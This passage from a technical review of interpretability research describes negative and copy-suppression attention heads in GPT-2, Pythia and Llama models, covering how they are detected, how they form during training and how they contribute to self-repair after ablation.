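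2. Multiply the vector for the first token by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In most models, Elhelo and Geva first pass the token through the first MLP, as earlier studies of GPT-2 small had done.
3. Check whether the second token of the pair is among the k highest-scoring tokens.
4. Calculate the share of pairs that pass.

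relation score = pairs whose second token is in the top k / all pairs

If the score reaches 15%, the head counts as implementing the relation. To find suppression, Elhelo and Geva reverse the sign of all the token scores, so a pair passes when its second token is among the k tokens the head would lower most.

For copying names in GPT-2, k is 1 and there are 132 names. A head is therefore a name suppressor if, for at least 20 names, it would lower that name more than any other token. This test is stricter for each name than the negative copy score from the original indirect-object study, which counted a name if it was among the five most lowered tokens. But it requires far fewer names to pass than the 98% that heads 10.7 and 11.10 reached on that score.

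To check whether a 15% threshold was too low, Elhelo and Geva also applied MAPS to random matrices with the same mean and spread as the trained ones. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices counted as implementing any of the relations, compared with 250 of the real heads. In the five other models they tested, no random matrix did.

In GPT-2 small, MAPS labels all three name movers as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors. This is a useful check but hardly independent evidence, since MAPS uses nearly the same calculation as the copy scores. However, MAPS covers every head in the model, and it found 21 more name copiers, including six of the eight backup name movers. Elhelo and Geva describe one of the two backup heads it missed as a backup negative mover. This is presumably head 9.7, which differs from the other backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. If so,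 its weights don't give it a clear label either.

Head 8.11, one of the newly found name copiers, has a relation score of 88% based on its weights, but how often its output actually promotes a name depends on the prompt. After the words "This is a document about" and a name, it promoted the name for only 23% of names. When the prompt instead gave examples of copying, such as "John->John", the figure was 92%, probably because the head attended to the name much more. The effect of a head that suppresses names also depends on its attention, so the OV circuit alone doesn't settle whether a head is negative on a given task.

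Each of the five mover heads in GPT-2 small, including the negative ones, implements many relations besides copying or suppressing names, so the labels describe only part of what these heads do.

Some of the suppression that MAPS finds is not copy suppression. By its criteria, 19 heads in GPT-2 XL and 10 in Llama 3.1 70B lower the score of the capital of a country they attend to. Such a head could attend to "Spain" and lower the score of "Madrid" even if "Madrid" had never appeared in the text. A model could use this to answer the negated question about Spain's capital, but the weights don't show whether any of these heads is used this way.

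### Writers and cancellers

The best evidence for treating "negative" as a role comes from Wang, who studied how three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, infer a rule from examples. Each prompt contains four labelled pairs of numbers and a fifth pair without a label:

"3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,"

Under this rule, a pair gets the label A if its sum is more than 7, so the answer here is A. The rule belongs to a family that Wang calls hierarchical. The other rules in that family depend on whether the first number is above 3, whether the second is above 3, or whether the two are equal. Rules in a second, modular family depend on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

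Wang first selected heads whose direct logit attribution depended on the labels in the examples, along with those whose attribution was largest in either direction. To give each head a role, the study used pairs of prompts with the same final question but examples that followed different rules. Wang ran the model on the prompt with the changed rule and restored one head's direct contribution from the original prompt:

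head's effect = (score after restoring the head − score on the changed prompt) / (score on the original prompt − score on the changed prompt)

The score is the logit difference between the correct label and the other one. A head is a *writer* if its average effect is at least 5%, and a *canceller* if it is −5% or lower, provided the effect is statistically significant. So restoring a canceller moves the model away from the answer it would give on the original prompt. Across the three models and two families, there were 54 writer labels and 27 canceller labels, with some heads counted twice, once for each family.

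Wang then zero-ablated whole groups of heads on 500 new prompts per setting. The middle columns show the change in score, in nats (natural-log units).

| Rules and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
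| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. These are total effects, because the removal could also change what later layers computed, but they agree in direction with the direct effects Wang used to assign the roles.

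In the first row, each group has a clear effect on its own, but removing both leaves the average score unchanged. This exact balance depends on zero ablation. When Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead, removing both groups lowered the score by 0.17.

Cancellers can oppose the correct answer on some tasks and support it on others. Wang tested the groups found on one family of rules by removing them on the other, and the cancellers still opposed the correct label in every model. Wang then applied the groups from the 410M model to prompts that ask for antonyms. Removing the hierarchical cancellers lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56, so this group supports the right answer on that task. On prompts asking for a country's capital, the same group opposed the correct answer.

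This reversal goes further than head 10.7's change of sign between tasks. Head 10.7 helps by lowering a wrong word's logit, but here Wang measured only the correct antonym's logit. Lowering other words' logits would not directly change the antonym's, so at least some heads in the group seem to promote the antonym, either directly or through later layers. Part of the drop could also be a shift in every logit, which comparing the antonym's logit with a wrong answer's would reveal.

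The reversal probably doesn't involve the whole group. Three of the six hierarchical cancellers in the 410M model, heads 11.4, 12.0 and 14.3, also make up the entire modular canceller group. Removing only those three had no detectable effect on the correct antonym's logit, so the large effect must depend on the other three heads, 10.8, 13.1 and 19.15. Head 11.4 supported antonyms when Wang removed it alone, but its effect was only 0.069.

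It is also unclear whether cancellers perform copy suppression. Almost all of head 11.4's negative attribution comes from the positions of the labels in the examples, which are also the possible answers, so the head could be lowering a label that the model is about to repeat. Most cancellers have a writer in an earlier layer whose prediction they could respond to. But on the modular rules, the earliest writers in the 410M model are in the same layer as 11.4, so any prediction that 11.4 responds to must come from another component.

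A more serious problem is that the models can barely do the task. Before any removal, their accuracy was between 54.6% and 60.8% on a choice between two labels. The labels may also not be equally common. If the rules and number pairs are drawn evenly, about 61% of hierarchical pairs and 71% of modular pairs fail the condition. A model that ignored the examples and always gave the more common label would then do at least as well as these models. On modular rules, removing the writers from the 1B model cut accuracy to 31.2%, close to what always giving the less common label would achieve.

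Some of the accuracy gains could therefore come from a shift towards the more common label rather than from following the rule better. Replacing the cancellers with their average outputs is a partial check, because it keeps any constant push towards one label. With this replacement, the correct label still gained support in all six settings, but accuracy rose in only five and fell by 0.2 points in the sixth. The evidence that the cancellers oppose the correct label is therefore stronger than the evidence for the accuracy gains. These results come from a single-author preprint that used small models and artificial rules, and they need to be repeated on a task that the models can do well.

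Dahiya and Blondin, who also studied Pythia, looked for the head that does most to lower the repeated name on the indirect-object task. They found head 12.12 in the 410M model and 11.0 in the 1B model. Neither is among the cancellers Wang found in the same model. The two studies selected heads differently, and a name suppressor may be inactive when the prompt contains only numbers and labels. Still, a search for suppressing heads on one task would have missed the main ones on the other.

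### Two cases that are hard to classify

Head 8.10 in GPT-2 small is one of the four S-inhibition heads, which help the model choose "Mary". Yet McDougall and colleagues list it with the negative heads because of its effect on *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

entropy = − sum over all tokens of p × log(p)

Comparing the entropy of the model's output with and without each head's direct contribution shows that most heads lower the entropy, making the model more certain. Head 10.7 raises it most, and heads 11.10 and 8.10 also stand out.

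These findings about head 8.10 are compatible because they concern different routes. The head helps on the indirect-object task mainly through the name movers, while the entropy result concerns what it adds directly to the logits. It can therefore be important for that task and still make the model less certain in general. Calling it "negative" or "helpful" is inadequate without naming the route.

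Raising the entropy is also weaker evidence of suppression than lowering the logit of an attended token. Suppose a model gives one word 90% and another 10%. A head can make them equally likely by subtracting 2.2 from the first word's logit or by adding 2.2 to the second's. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 either way, but only the subtraction suppresses a word. There is separate evidence that heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logits of the tokens they attend to, but the entropy result alone doesn't establish this for 8.10.

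The other hard case comes from a January 2025 paper on small transformers trained to sort lists. In these models, some heads lower the scores of tokens that another head copies, and the paper relates this to copy suppression in GPT-2. But the suppressing heads run in parallel with the copying head, so they can't receive its output.

That rules out the second step of copy suppression, because the suppressing heads must work from the same input as the copying head and can't respond to what it predicts. Like head 10.7, they lower the score of a token that copying raises. The term "copy suppression" therefore covers more than one mechanism, unless it requires a head to respond to an earlier prediction, in which case the sorting models contain suppressing heads that don't perform copy suppression.

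### How much is known about larger models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with fewer than two billion parameters. MAPS gives the broadest survey of larger models. The table shows how many heads Elhelo and Geva found to copy or suppress names, and the highest suppression score of any head.

| Model | Heads that copy names | Heads that suppress names | Highest suppression score |
|---|---|---|---|
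| GPT-2 XL | 71 | 23 | 97% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 9 | 96% |
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 7 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 3 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 8 | 66% |

Every one of these models has heads whose weights would lower a name they attend to, though they are rare in the model with 70 billion parameters, at 8 out of 5,120 heads. Those eight may not all be separate cases, because heads in the Llama models share some of their weights in groups, and heads in one group often get the same label. The percentages aren't strictly comparable across families, because Elhelo and Geva set k to 3 for the Llama models to allow for their larger vocabulary, which has more tokens for the same word.

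Elhelo and Geva also checked the labels against the heads' actual outputs on short prompts that end with a name. Across the heads in each model, the suppression score computed from the weights correlated with how often the output lowered the name, at 0.83 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.72 in Pythia 12B. This supports the labels as descriptions of what the heads write. It is only weak evidence of how much the heads matter to a prediction, because the ablation experiments removed heads that promote a relation rather than heads that suppress one.

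Experiments that intervene on larger models have had mixed results. Strengthening three heads in Pythia 6.9B made it repeat a false statement less often, but a later replication found no similarly dominant pair of suppressing heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Dahiya and Blondin tested the indirect-object task in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, but identified individual suppressing heads only in models of up to 1 billion.

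These results don't show why the heads in larger models attend where they do. MAPS doesn't examine the QK circuit, so a head it labels as a name suppressor might attend to a name because the model is about to repeat it, as head 10.7 does, or for some unrelated reason.

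## Why training produces these heads

Ablating head 10.7 in the finished model can show whether it lowers GPT-2 small's average loss, but not why it formed. Training changes every weight in the direction that lowers the loss at that moment, and the rest of the model keeps changing afterwards, so a head may start out correcting one problem and end up useful for another. For example, McDougall and colleagues think 10.7's suppression of related words, such as "prison" after "prisons", may have appeared only after the head formed for some other reason.

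### Loss, entropy and overconfidence

On web text, the head's direct effect lowers the average loss by about 0.01, the same as raising the probability of every actual next token by 1% of its value. The average is small because the head hurts almost as many predictions as it helps, so its larger individual effects mostly cancel out.

Unlike most heads, 10.7 also raises the entropy of the output. Being less certain doesn't necessarily make a model better, so McDougall and colleagues measured *calibration*, which is how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy. In a perfectly calibrated model, tokens given a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If the 70% tokens are correct only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident.

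The researchers plotted GPT-2 small's accuracy against its predicted probabilities and compared the gap between this curve and perfect calibration with the gap for a model that makes every prediction with complete certainty. The score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a completely overconfident one. When they removed each head's direct effect in turn, they found that most heads increase overconfidence. Heads 10.7, 11.10 and 8.10 stood out for reducing it.

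The size of this effect is less clear. McDougall and colleagues write that removing head 10.7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident overall. But removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident, so this sentence conflicts with their own measurement. They may have meant that adding the head's effect causes the shift to underconfidence. The entropy result also suggests that the head reduces confidence, so the sentence is probably wrong.

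### Hedging with numbers

These results fit the early suggestion that negative heads hedge. Suppose the model has to choose between a word it could copy from earlier in the text and one alternative, and copying is right 80% of the time. Let g be the copied word's logit minus the alternative's, and q the share of cases where copying is right. Then:

loss when copying is right = ln(1 + exp(−g))

loss when copying is wrong = g + ln(1 + exp(−g))

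average loss = ln(1 + exp(−g)) + (1 − q) × g

| Logit gap g | Probability of the copied word | Loss when copying is right | Loss when copying is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.82 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the copying heads produce a logit gap of 4, a later head that lowers the copied word's logit by 2.61 cuts the average loss from 0.82 to 0.50, which is the minimum. The slope of the average loss with respect to the gap is p − q, where p is the probability the model gives the copied word and q is how often that word is correct, so the loss is lowest when p equals q. Suppressing the word further, to a gap of 0, raises the loss.

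The later head raises the loss by about 0.2 on the 80% of prompts where copying is right, but lowers it by 2.4 on the other 20%, so it lowers the average loss. A researcher who tested only prompts where copying is right, such as the standard indirect-object sentences, would see only the increase.

The example shows that a smaller gap would be better, but not why a separate head should produce it, since training could get the same result by making the copying heads write less. One possible reason is that a later head can respond to the combined output of several copying heads. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer, so neither can adjust to what the other writes. If each promotes "Mary" by an amount that would be right on its own, the total is too large. The measurements on GPT-2 small don't test this explanation.

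Head 10.7 mainly lowers words that are already in the text, so any theory of its origin has to explain why copied words in particular need correcting. A general need for caution wouldn't explain this selectivity, since entropy neurons can reduce confidence across the whole vocabulary.

### Three theories of origin

McDougall and colleagues say they don't know why such heads form. They offer three theories and suggest a way to test each one.

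The first idea, hedging, is that the heads reduce overconfidence. In the example above, increasing the gap from 4 to 5 would lower the loss by 0.01 when copying is right and raise it by 0.99 when copying is wrong. If this is why negative heads form, then when they form they should help most where the model gives a wrong token a very high probability.

Another theory is that the heads correct naive copying. Most English words are more likely to appear in a text if they have already appeared in it, so early in training a model might learn to promote any word already in the text. This rule is useful but leads to errors such as "All's fair in love and love". A head in a later layer could correct those errors even when the wrong word's probability is modest. If so, negative heads should form at about the same time as copying heads.

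The remaining theory is that negative heads form to offset an effect of tied embeddings, the use of one matrix for both input and output. The current token's vector enters the residual stream directly, and if it is still there at the end, it adds its own squared length to that token's logit (before the final rescaling). Other tokens get the dot product of two different vectors, which is usually smaller. So after "the", the model has a built-in tendency to predict "the" again. A head could offset this by attending to the current token and lowering its logit. If negative heads form for this reason, they should attend to the current token early in training.

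The words that head 10.7 doesn't suppress are largely function words. All three theories lead us to expect this, so it doesn't help us choose between them. McDougall and colleagues point out that function words tend to have shorter output vectors in GPT-2 small, which might make the model's predictions of them less confident and also makes the tied-embedding problem smaller. Seeing "of" once is also little evidence that it will appear again, so there is no reason to copy it naively.

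In a 2023 preprint, McDougall and colleagues report copy suppression in the Pythia models. These models have untied embeddings, meaning separate input and output matrices, and were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. So neither tied embeddings nor dropout is necessary for copy suppression.

Tied embeddings could still make copy suppression stronger. McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 small and in GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, all of which have tied embeddings, while copy suppression in Pythia was weaker. But these model families differ in other ways, and size also seems to matter. The researchers found that heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters had much smaller suppressing effects than those in small models, perhaps because larger models spread suppression over more heads. A fair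 test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their embeddings are tied.

In the fully trained model, head 10.7's attention depends mainly on the word the model is about to predict, whereas the tied-embedding theory would suggest that it depends on the word the model has just read. But the theory is about how the head first formed, and the head's attention may have changed later in training.

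### Models that first prefer the wrong name

Testing these theories properly requires copies of a model saved during training. Each Pythia model comes with 154 such checkpoints, mostly 1,000 training steps apart. Each step updates the weights once, using about 2.1 million tokens of text. Dahiya and Blondin used these checkpoints to trace how the models learn the indirect-object task.

The models start near chance, then get worse at the task, preferring "John", before they get better. Dahiya and Blondin call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the *floor*. In the 160-million-parameter model, the floor comes at step 2,000, where the model ranks "Mary" above "John" on only 31.7% of prompts. The mean logit difference is −0.753 at that step and 3.790 at the end of training.

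Meanwhile, the model was getting better at predicting text in general. Its average loss on a fixed sample of training-style text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000. The average loss alone would not have shown that the model had begun to rank the wrong name above the correct one.

Despite this preference, the model gives "John" a mean probability of only 2.4% at the floor, compared with 1.2% for "Mary". On 98.7% of prompts, the most likely next token is neither name.

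The dip appears to be a regular feature of training. Dahiya and Blondin found it in nine other training runs of the 160M model that differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. Mean accuracy at the lowest point in those runs was 27.7%. The dip also appeared with new names and sentence templates, and with two-token names.

### The heads that copy the repeated name

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin searched for heads that hurt performance at the floor. They used one set of prompts to choose 21 of the 160M model's 144 heads, then tested those heads on prompts with different names and templates. In the test, they replaced each head's output at the end of the sentence with its average over similar sentences in which no name repeats.

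This raised the logit difference by 0.80, about as much as the model's whole preference for the wrong name. It rose by 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. As a control, the researchers built 200 other sets of heads from the same layers, with similar attention and output strength. On a new set of prompts, replacing the original 21 heads in the 160M model raised the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing a control set never raised it by more than 0.06.

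That test shows that the heads favour the repeated name, but not that they copy it. To check for copying, the researchers replaced only the information the heads read at the first mention of "John" with what they would have read if another name had been there. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads were promoting whichever name they read at that position.

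### When the suppressing head appears

Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the head that, at the end of training, does most to lower the repeated name. They replaced each head's output with its average over the prompts and chose the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. In the 160M model, this was head 8.9. Replacing its output reduced the finished model's logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13. They then traced this head back through the earlier checkpoints.

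| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct contribution to John's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

When accuracy on the task is at its lowest, the head has almost no effect on "John". A thousand steps later, it attends mostly to that name, and accuracy is recovering. The main suppressing heads in the 410M and 1B models also have little effect at their lowest points, though the 1B model was measured only then and at the end of training.

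A head that becomes active during the recovery may not have caused it. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin took the head's query, key, value and output weights from the end of training and put them into the model from its lowest point, before the recovery. They changed nothing else, so the transplanted head read the early model's residual stream.

| Model | Logit difference at the floor | With the transplanted head | At the end of training | Share of the improvement recovered |
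|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 3.790 | 35% |
| 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 3.093 | 68% |
| 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 3.226 | 41% |

In all three models, changing one head was enough to make the model prefer "Mary" on average. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead recovered between −5% and 11% of the improvement. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised the 160M model's logit difference only to −0.535. Training therefore had to change where the head attends and what it writes, not just strengthen its output.

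The transplant shows that the later weights would have helped the early model with this task, but not that the task is why training produced them, because the researchers did not report whether the transplant also lowered the early model's loss on ordinary text. Sentences like these could have contributed only a little to reducing the loss. With "John" at a probability of 2.4%, removing it completely would lower the loss on such a sentence by only about 0.02. If the head formed because it directly reduced the loss, most of the benefit probably came from other text, where the model gave repeated words a higher probability.

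### What the timing supports

The naive-copying theory fits this history best. The Pythia models first copy a repeated name where they shouldn't, and soon after, a head that lowers that name's logit becomes active. In a separate 160M model with more frequent checkpoints, a group of copying heads was already harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint compared. A group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

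In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report similar timing in a wider range of Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they found the circuit for the task, scored each head in it for copy suppression, and added up the scores. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000. Copy-suppression heads appeared over the same period, though how quickly and how strongly they developed varied between models.

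This agrees with the timing in the 160M model but can't show which type of head came first. Tigges and colleagues caution that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does the task badly, are generally not meaningful, and the dip occurs during that period. They also tracked heads that copy the correct name, whereas the harmful heads at the bottom of the dip copy the repeated name.

The timing offers little support for the overconfidence theory. Under that theory, the model should be making very confident wrong predictions when the head forms, but it gave "John" a probability of only 2.4% shortly before head 8.9 became active. The model may have been far more confident when copying words in other kinds of text, so the theory remains possible. Testing it would require checking which predictions the head improved most around step 3,000.

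Tied embeddings can't explain these heads in Pythia, because its embeddings are untied. Dahiya and Blondin also studied two of the Stanford GPT-2 models, which have tied embeddings. At step 1,500, both models gave the repeated name a higher logit than the correct one, and replacing the head that would later most support the correct name changed the logit difference by only about −0.002. If heads in these models had formed to offset tied embeddings, we might expect them to be active early, since the problem exists from the start of training. But this is weak evidence, because a head could lower the current token's logit without affecting the choice between the two names.

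### The difference from head 10.7

The Pythia head lowers the wrong name, so its usefulness is easy to see. Head 10.7 lowers the right name on the same task, so the Pythia results can't directly show why training would produce a head that opposes the correct answer.

Both heads could still have the same origin if training favours a head that lowers the score of whichever earlier word the model is about to copy, because such copies are often wrong. The head would then sometimes lower the score of a correct word. On a task where copying is nearly always right, the word it lowers would nearly always be the correct one. This would explain head 10.7 without assuming that lowering the score of "Mary" is itself useful.

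But head 8.9 may not work this way. In GPT-2 small, the name movers promote "Mary", which draws head 10.7's attention to "Mary". The fully trained Pythia model also prefers "Mary", yet head 8.9 gives 93% of its attention to the second "John". Tigges and colleagues suggest that in Pythia, both names are already strong predictions before the copy-suppression heads act, and these heads then lower the name that appears more often. This is plausible for head 8.9 because several layers follow it, so the model may not yet favour "Mary" when the head acts.

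Head 8.9's attention depends partly on the name being repeated. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP's output with its output on a sentence where no name repeats, the head's attention to the second mention fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost none of the MLP's effect reached the head directly, so other components must pass it on. They could do this by promoting "John", as copy suppression requires, or by sending a separate signal that the name is a duplicate. Changing only the prediction of "John" in the head's query would help distinguish the two.

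### Why copying comes first

Dahiya and Blondin leave open why the models learn to copy before they learn to suppress. Suppression may come later because a head that lowers copied words can't reduce the loss until something promotes those words. The order might also come from the training data, if copying is right much more often than it is wrong.

They tested the second idea by training small two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98% of the examples, the correct answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the correct answer was the middle one, much as "Mary" is correct when "John" appears twice. In all ten training runs, accuracy on the rare examples fell below chance at some point. A common copying rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce a dip, though the researchers did not look for a suppressing head in these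 models.

The frequency of the exception also mattered in eight-layer models trained on ordinary text mixed with indirect-object sentences. When these sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy on new names fell below chance and then recovered. Accuracy did not dip at 30%, and models trained without these sentences never learned the task. So whether a model passes through a stage of wrong copying depends at least partly on its training data.

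None of these experiments shows whether copying has to develop before suppression can. Dahiya and Blondin suggest changing how copying develops during training, then measuring the effect on suppression. If a model that never learned to copy repeated words also never developed a suppressing head, that would be much stronger evidence for the naive-copying theory than the order in which copying and suppression appear.

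## How negative heads compensate when other heads are removed

In a fully trained model, a copy suppression head still depends on the heads that copy. Head 10.7 lowers the logit for "Mary" because the name movers have promoted it, so removing the name movers changes what 10.7 does.

Wang and colleagues discovered this compensation when they removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though the name movers have the strongest positive direct effects on the task.

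To find out which heads had compensated, the researchers repeated the path patching with the name movers still removed. Some heads that had contributed only slightly to the correct answer now contributed the most. The researchers classed eight of these as backup name movers, using an arbitrary cut-off of an effect of at least 2%. Four, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, attend to "Mary" and copy it much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and promote both names, while 11.2 is biased toward "John". The eighth head, 9.7, is unusual.

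The negative name movers changed as well. Their combined effect became less negative, and 10.7 even began to favour the correct answer.

### Less to suppress

Simple arithmetic explains most of the negative heads' role in this compensation. Suppose the copying heads add 3 to Mary's logit, and a later negative head subtracts half of whatever they add. Removing the copying heads also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by 1.5 instead of 3.

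| | Copying heads | Suppressing head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | +3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Copying heads removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the copying heads costs 1.5, although their direct effect was 3. The suppressing head makes up the other 1.5 without ever promoting "Mary".

A suppressing head can compensate only by as much as it was lowering the correct answer. In this example, that is half of the loss, so a drop as small as 5% also requires other heads to increase their support for "Mary".

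The arithmetic also doesn't explain why head 10.7's effect turned positive, since a head that merely stops lowering "Mary" would have no effect. The head may now lower "John" more than "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues cut off the name movers' usual input to 10.7, the head attended about equally to "Mary" and the first "John". That comparison leaves out the second "John", and any attention there would lower "John" further, favoring the correct answer, "Mary".

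### Each head's share of the repair

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head contributes to self-repair. For each head c, let x be its direct contribution to the logit difference in the normal run and y its contribution after the ablation. Then:

share of head c = (y − x for head c) / (sum of y − x over all later components)

For example, if a head's contribution rises from −1.5 to −0.5 and the changes across all components add up to 2.5, the head's share is 40%. The shares add up to 100%, but a component whose contribution falls after the ablation has a negative share.

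Together, heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the repair, which is different from restoring 39% of the original logit difference. The paper's text describes removing all three name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9. The caption is more plausible, because 10.7 is in the same layer as the third name mover, 10.0, so removing 10.0 can't affect it.

Most of the remaining repair that McDougall and colleagues describe comes from backup heads, which work in the opposite way.

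| Heads | While the name movers promote "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | They attend more to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | They attend less, so they lower the logit less |
| Backup heads | They attend less to "Mary" | Raises its logit | They attend more, so they raise the logit more |

Both changes raise the logit difference. Some of the evidence for the attention column comes from the weights. In the ranking of 141 names by attention score, the copied name was near the top for negative heads but tended to be low for backup heads.

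### What the later heads respond to

If self-repair were entirely a response to the prediction of "Mary", it should depend on the part of the name movers' output that points along Mary's output vector. To test this, McDougall and colleagues edited the output of the name movers and head 10.7 before it reached the queries of later heads. In one version they kept only the part along Mary's output vector, and in the other they removed only that part. They held the normalisation fixed in both.

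Removing the part of the name movers' output along Mary's output vector made little difference to most backup heads, so those heads must respond mainly to something else that the name movers write. Another experiment supports this. Adding more of name mover 9.9's output to a backup head's query input tended to reduce that head's attention to "Mary", but adding only the part along Mary's output vector did not do so consistently.

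The earlier experiments showed that the negative heads' attention responds only partly to the prediction itself. McDougall and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 39% to copy suppression, because the negative heads lose their preference for "Mary" without the name movers' input. This is reasonable if copy suppression includes any signal that accompanies a copied word, but the prediction of "Mary" alone would explain less of the 39%.

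### How head 11.10 covers for head 10.7

When negative head 10.7 is removed, the other negative head, 11.10, also compensates by lowering "Mary" more. This happens in only one direction because 10.7 writes to the residual stream one layer before 11.10 reads it. Normally, 10.7 has already weakened the prediction of "Mary" by then, which leaves less for 11.10 to suppress.

Ablations of the isolated indirect-object circuit fit this account. With all its heads in place, the circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

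| Negative heads in the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| 10.7 and 11.10 | 3.10 |
| 10.7 only | 3.13 |
| 11.10 only | 3.27 |
| Neither | 4.07 |

Head 11.10 lowers the logit difference by 0.80 when head 10.7 is absent, but by only about 0.03 when 10.7 is present. Removing both heads raises the logit difference by nearly 1, but a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Their effects seem to overlap less in the full model, where 11.10 had a strong negative effect in path patching even with 10.7 in place.

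Here the compensation works against the correct answer, because removing one head that lowers the score of "Mary" makes the other head lower it more. "Repair" in this sense means restoring the original output, whether or not that output was good for the task.

McDougall and colleagues found a similar interaction on web text. They removed head 10.7's influence on later components but kept its direct effect on the logits. Head 11.10 then lacked the signal that 10.7 had already lowered a word's logit, so it should lower that logit again. Loss rose about twice as much as when they left the route from 10.7 to 11.10 intact. This suggests up to half of 10.7's small indirect effect on loss passes through 11.10. Surprisingly, the KL divergence hardly differed between the two conditions.

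### The Hydra effect

Components other than attention heads also compensate. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They used *resample ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its output on other text, and measured how this changed each later layer's direct effect on the most likely token.

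In the examples in "The Hydra Effect", removing one attention layer caused a later one to increase its support for the token. The effect is named after the mythical creature that grows new heads when one is cut off. Most other attention layers barely changed. The rest of the compensation came from the late MLPs, which erased the token less strongly. Weaker erasure offsets part of the lost support, as it does with head 10.7.

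To measure the total response, they added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. A linear fit between the removed layer's direct effect and the compensation was best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Later attention layers contributed more to the compensation when the researchers removed an early layer, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs suppressing less.

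In McGrath and colleagues' toy equation, y = x + f, removing x leaves the output y unchanged whether f erases x or backs it up, but only a backup replaces x's contribution. Under erasure, f cancels x when x is present and is zero when x is missing, so y is always zero. A backup f is zero when x is present and takes x's usual value when x is missing, so y keeps that value.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

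The indirect-object and fact prompts are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual heads on general text, using GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. For each head, they compared how much the correct token's logit changed after resample ablation with how much the head's direct effect changed:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

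If a head that adds 0.5 to the logit stops contributing and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair is normally negative for a negative head. If a head subtracts 0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.1, the rest of the model has offset 0.4 of the 0.5 increase that removal would otherwise cause, and self-repair is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Head L20H14 in Pythia-410M showed no clear relationship between its direct effect and the effect of removing it.

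Individual MLP neurons did part of the compensating. Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and identified the neuron that compensated most on each token. That neuron had typically been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the removal, even though the MLP layer as a whole usually raised it. They call this *anti-erasure*. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

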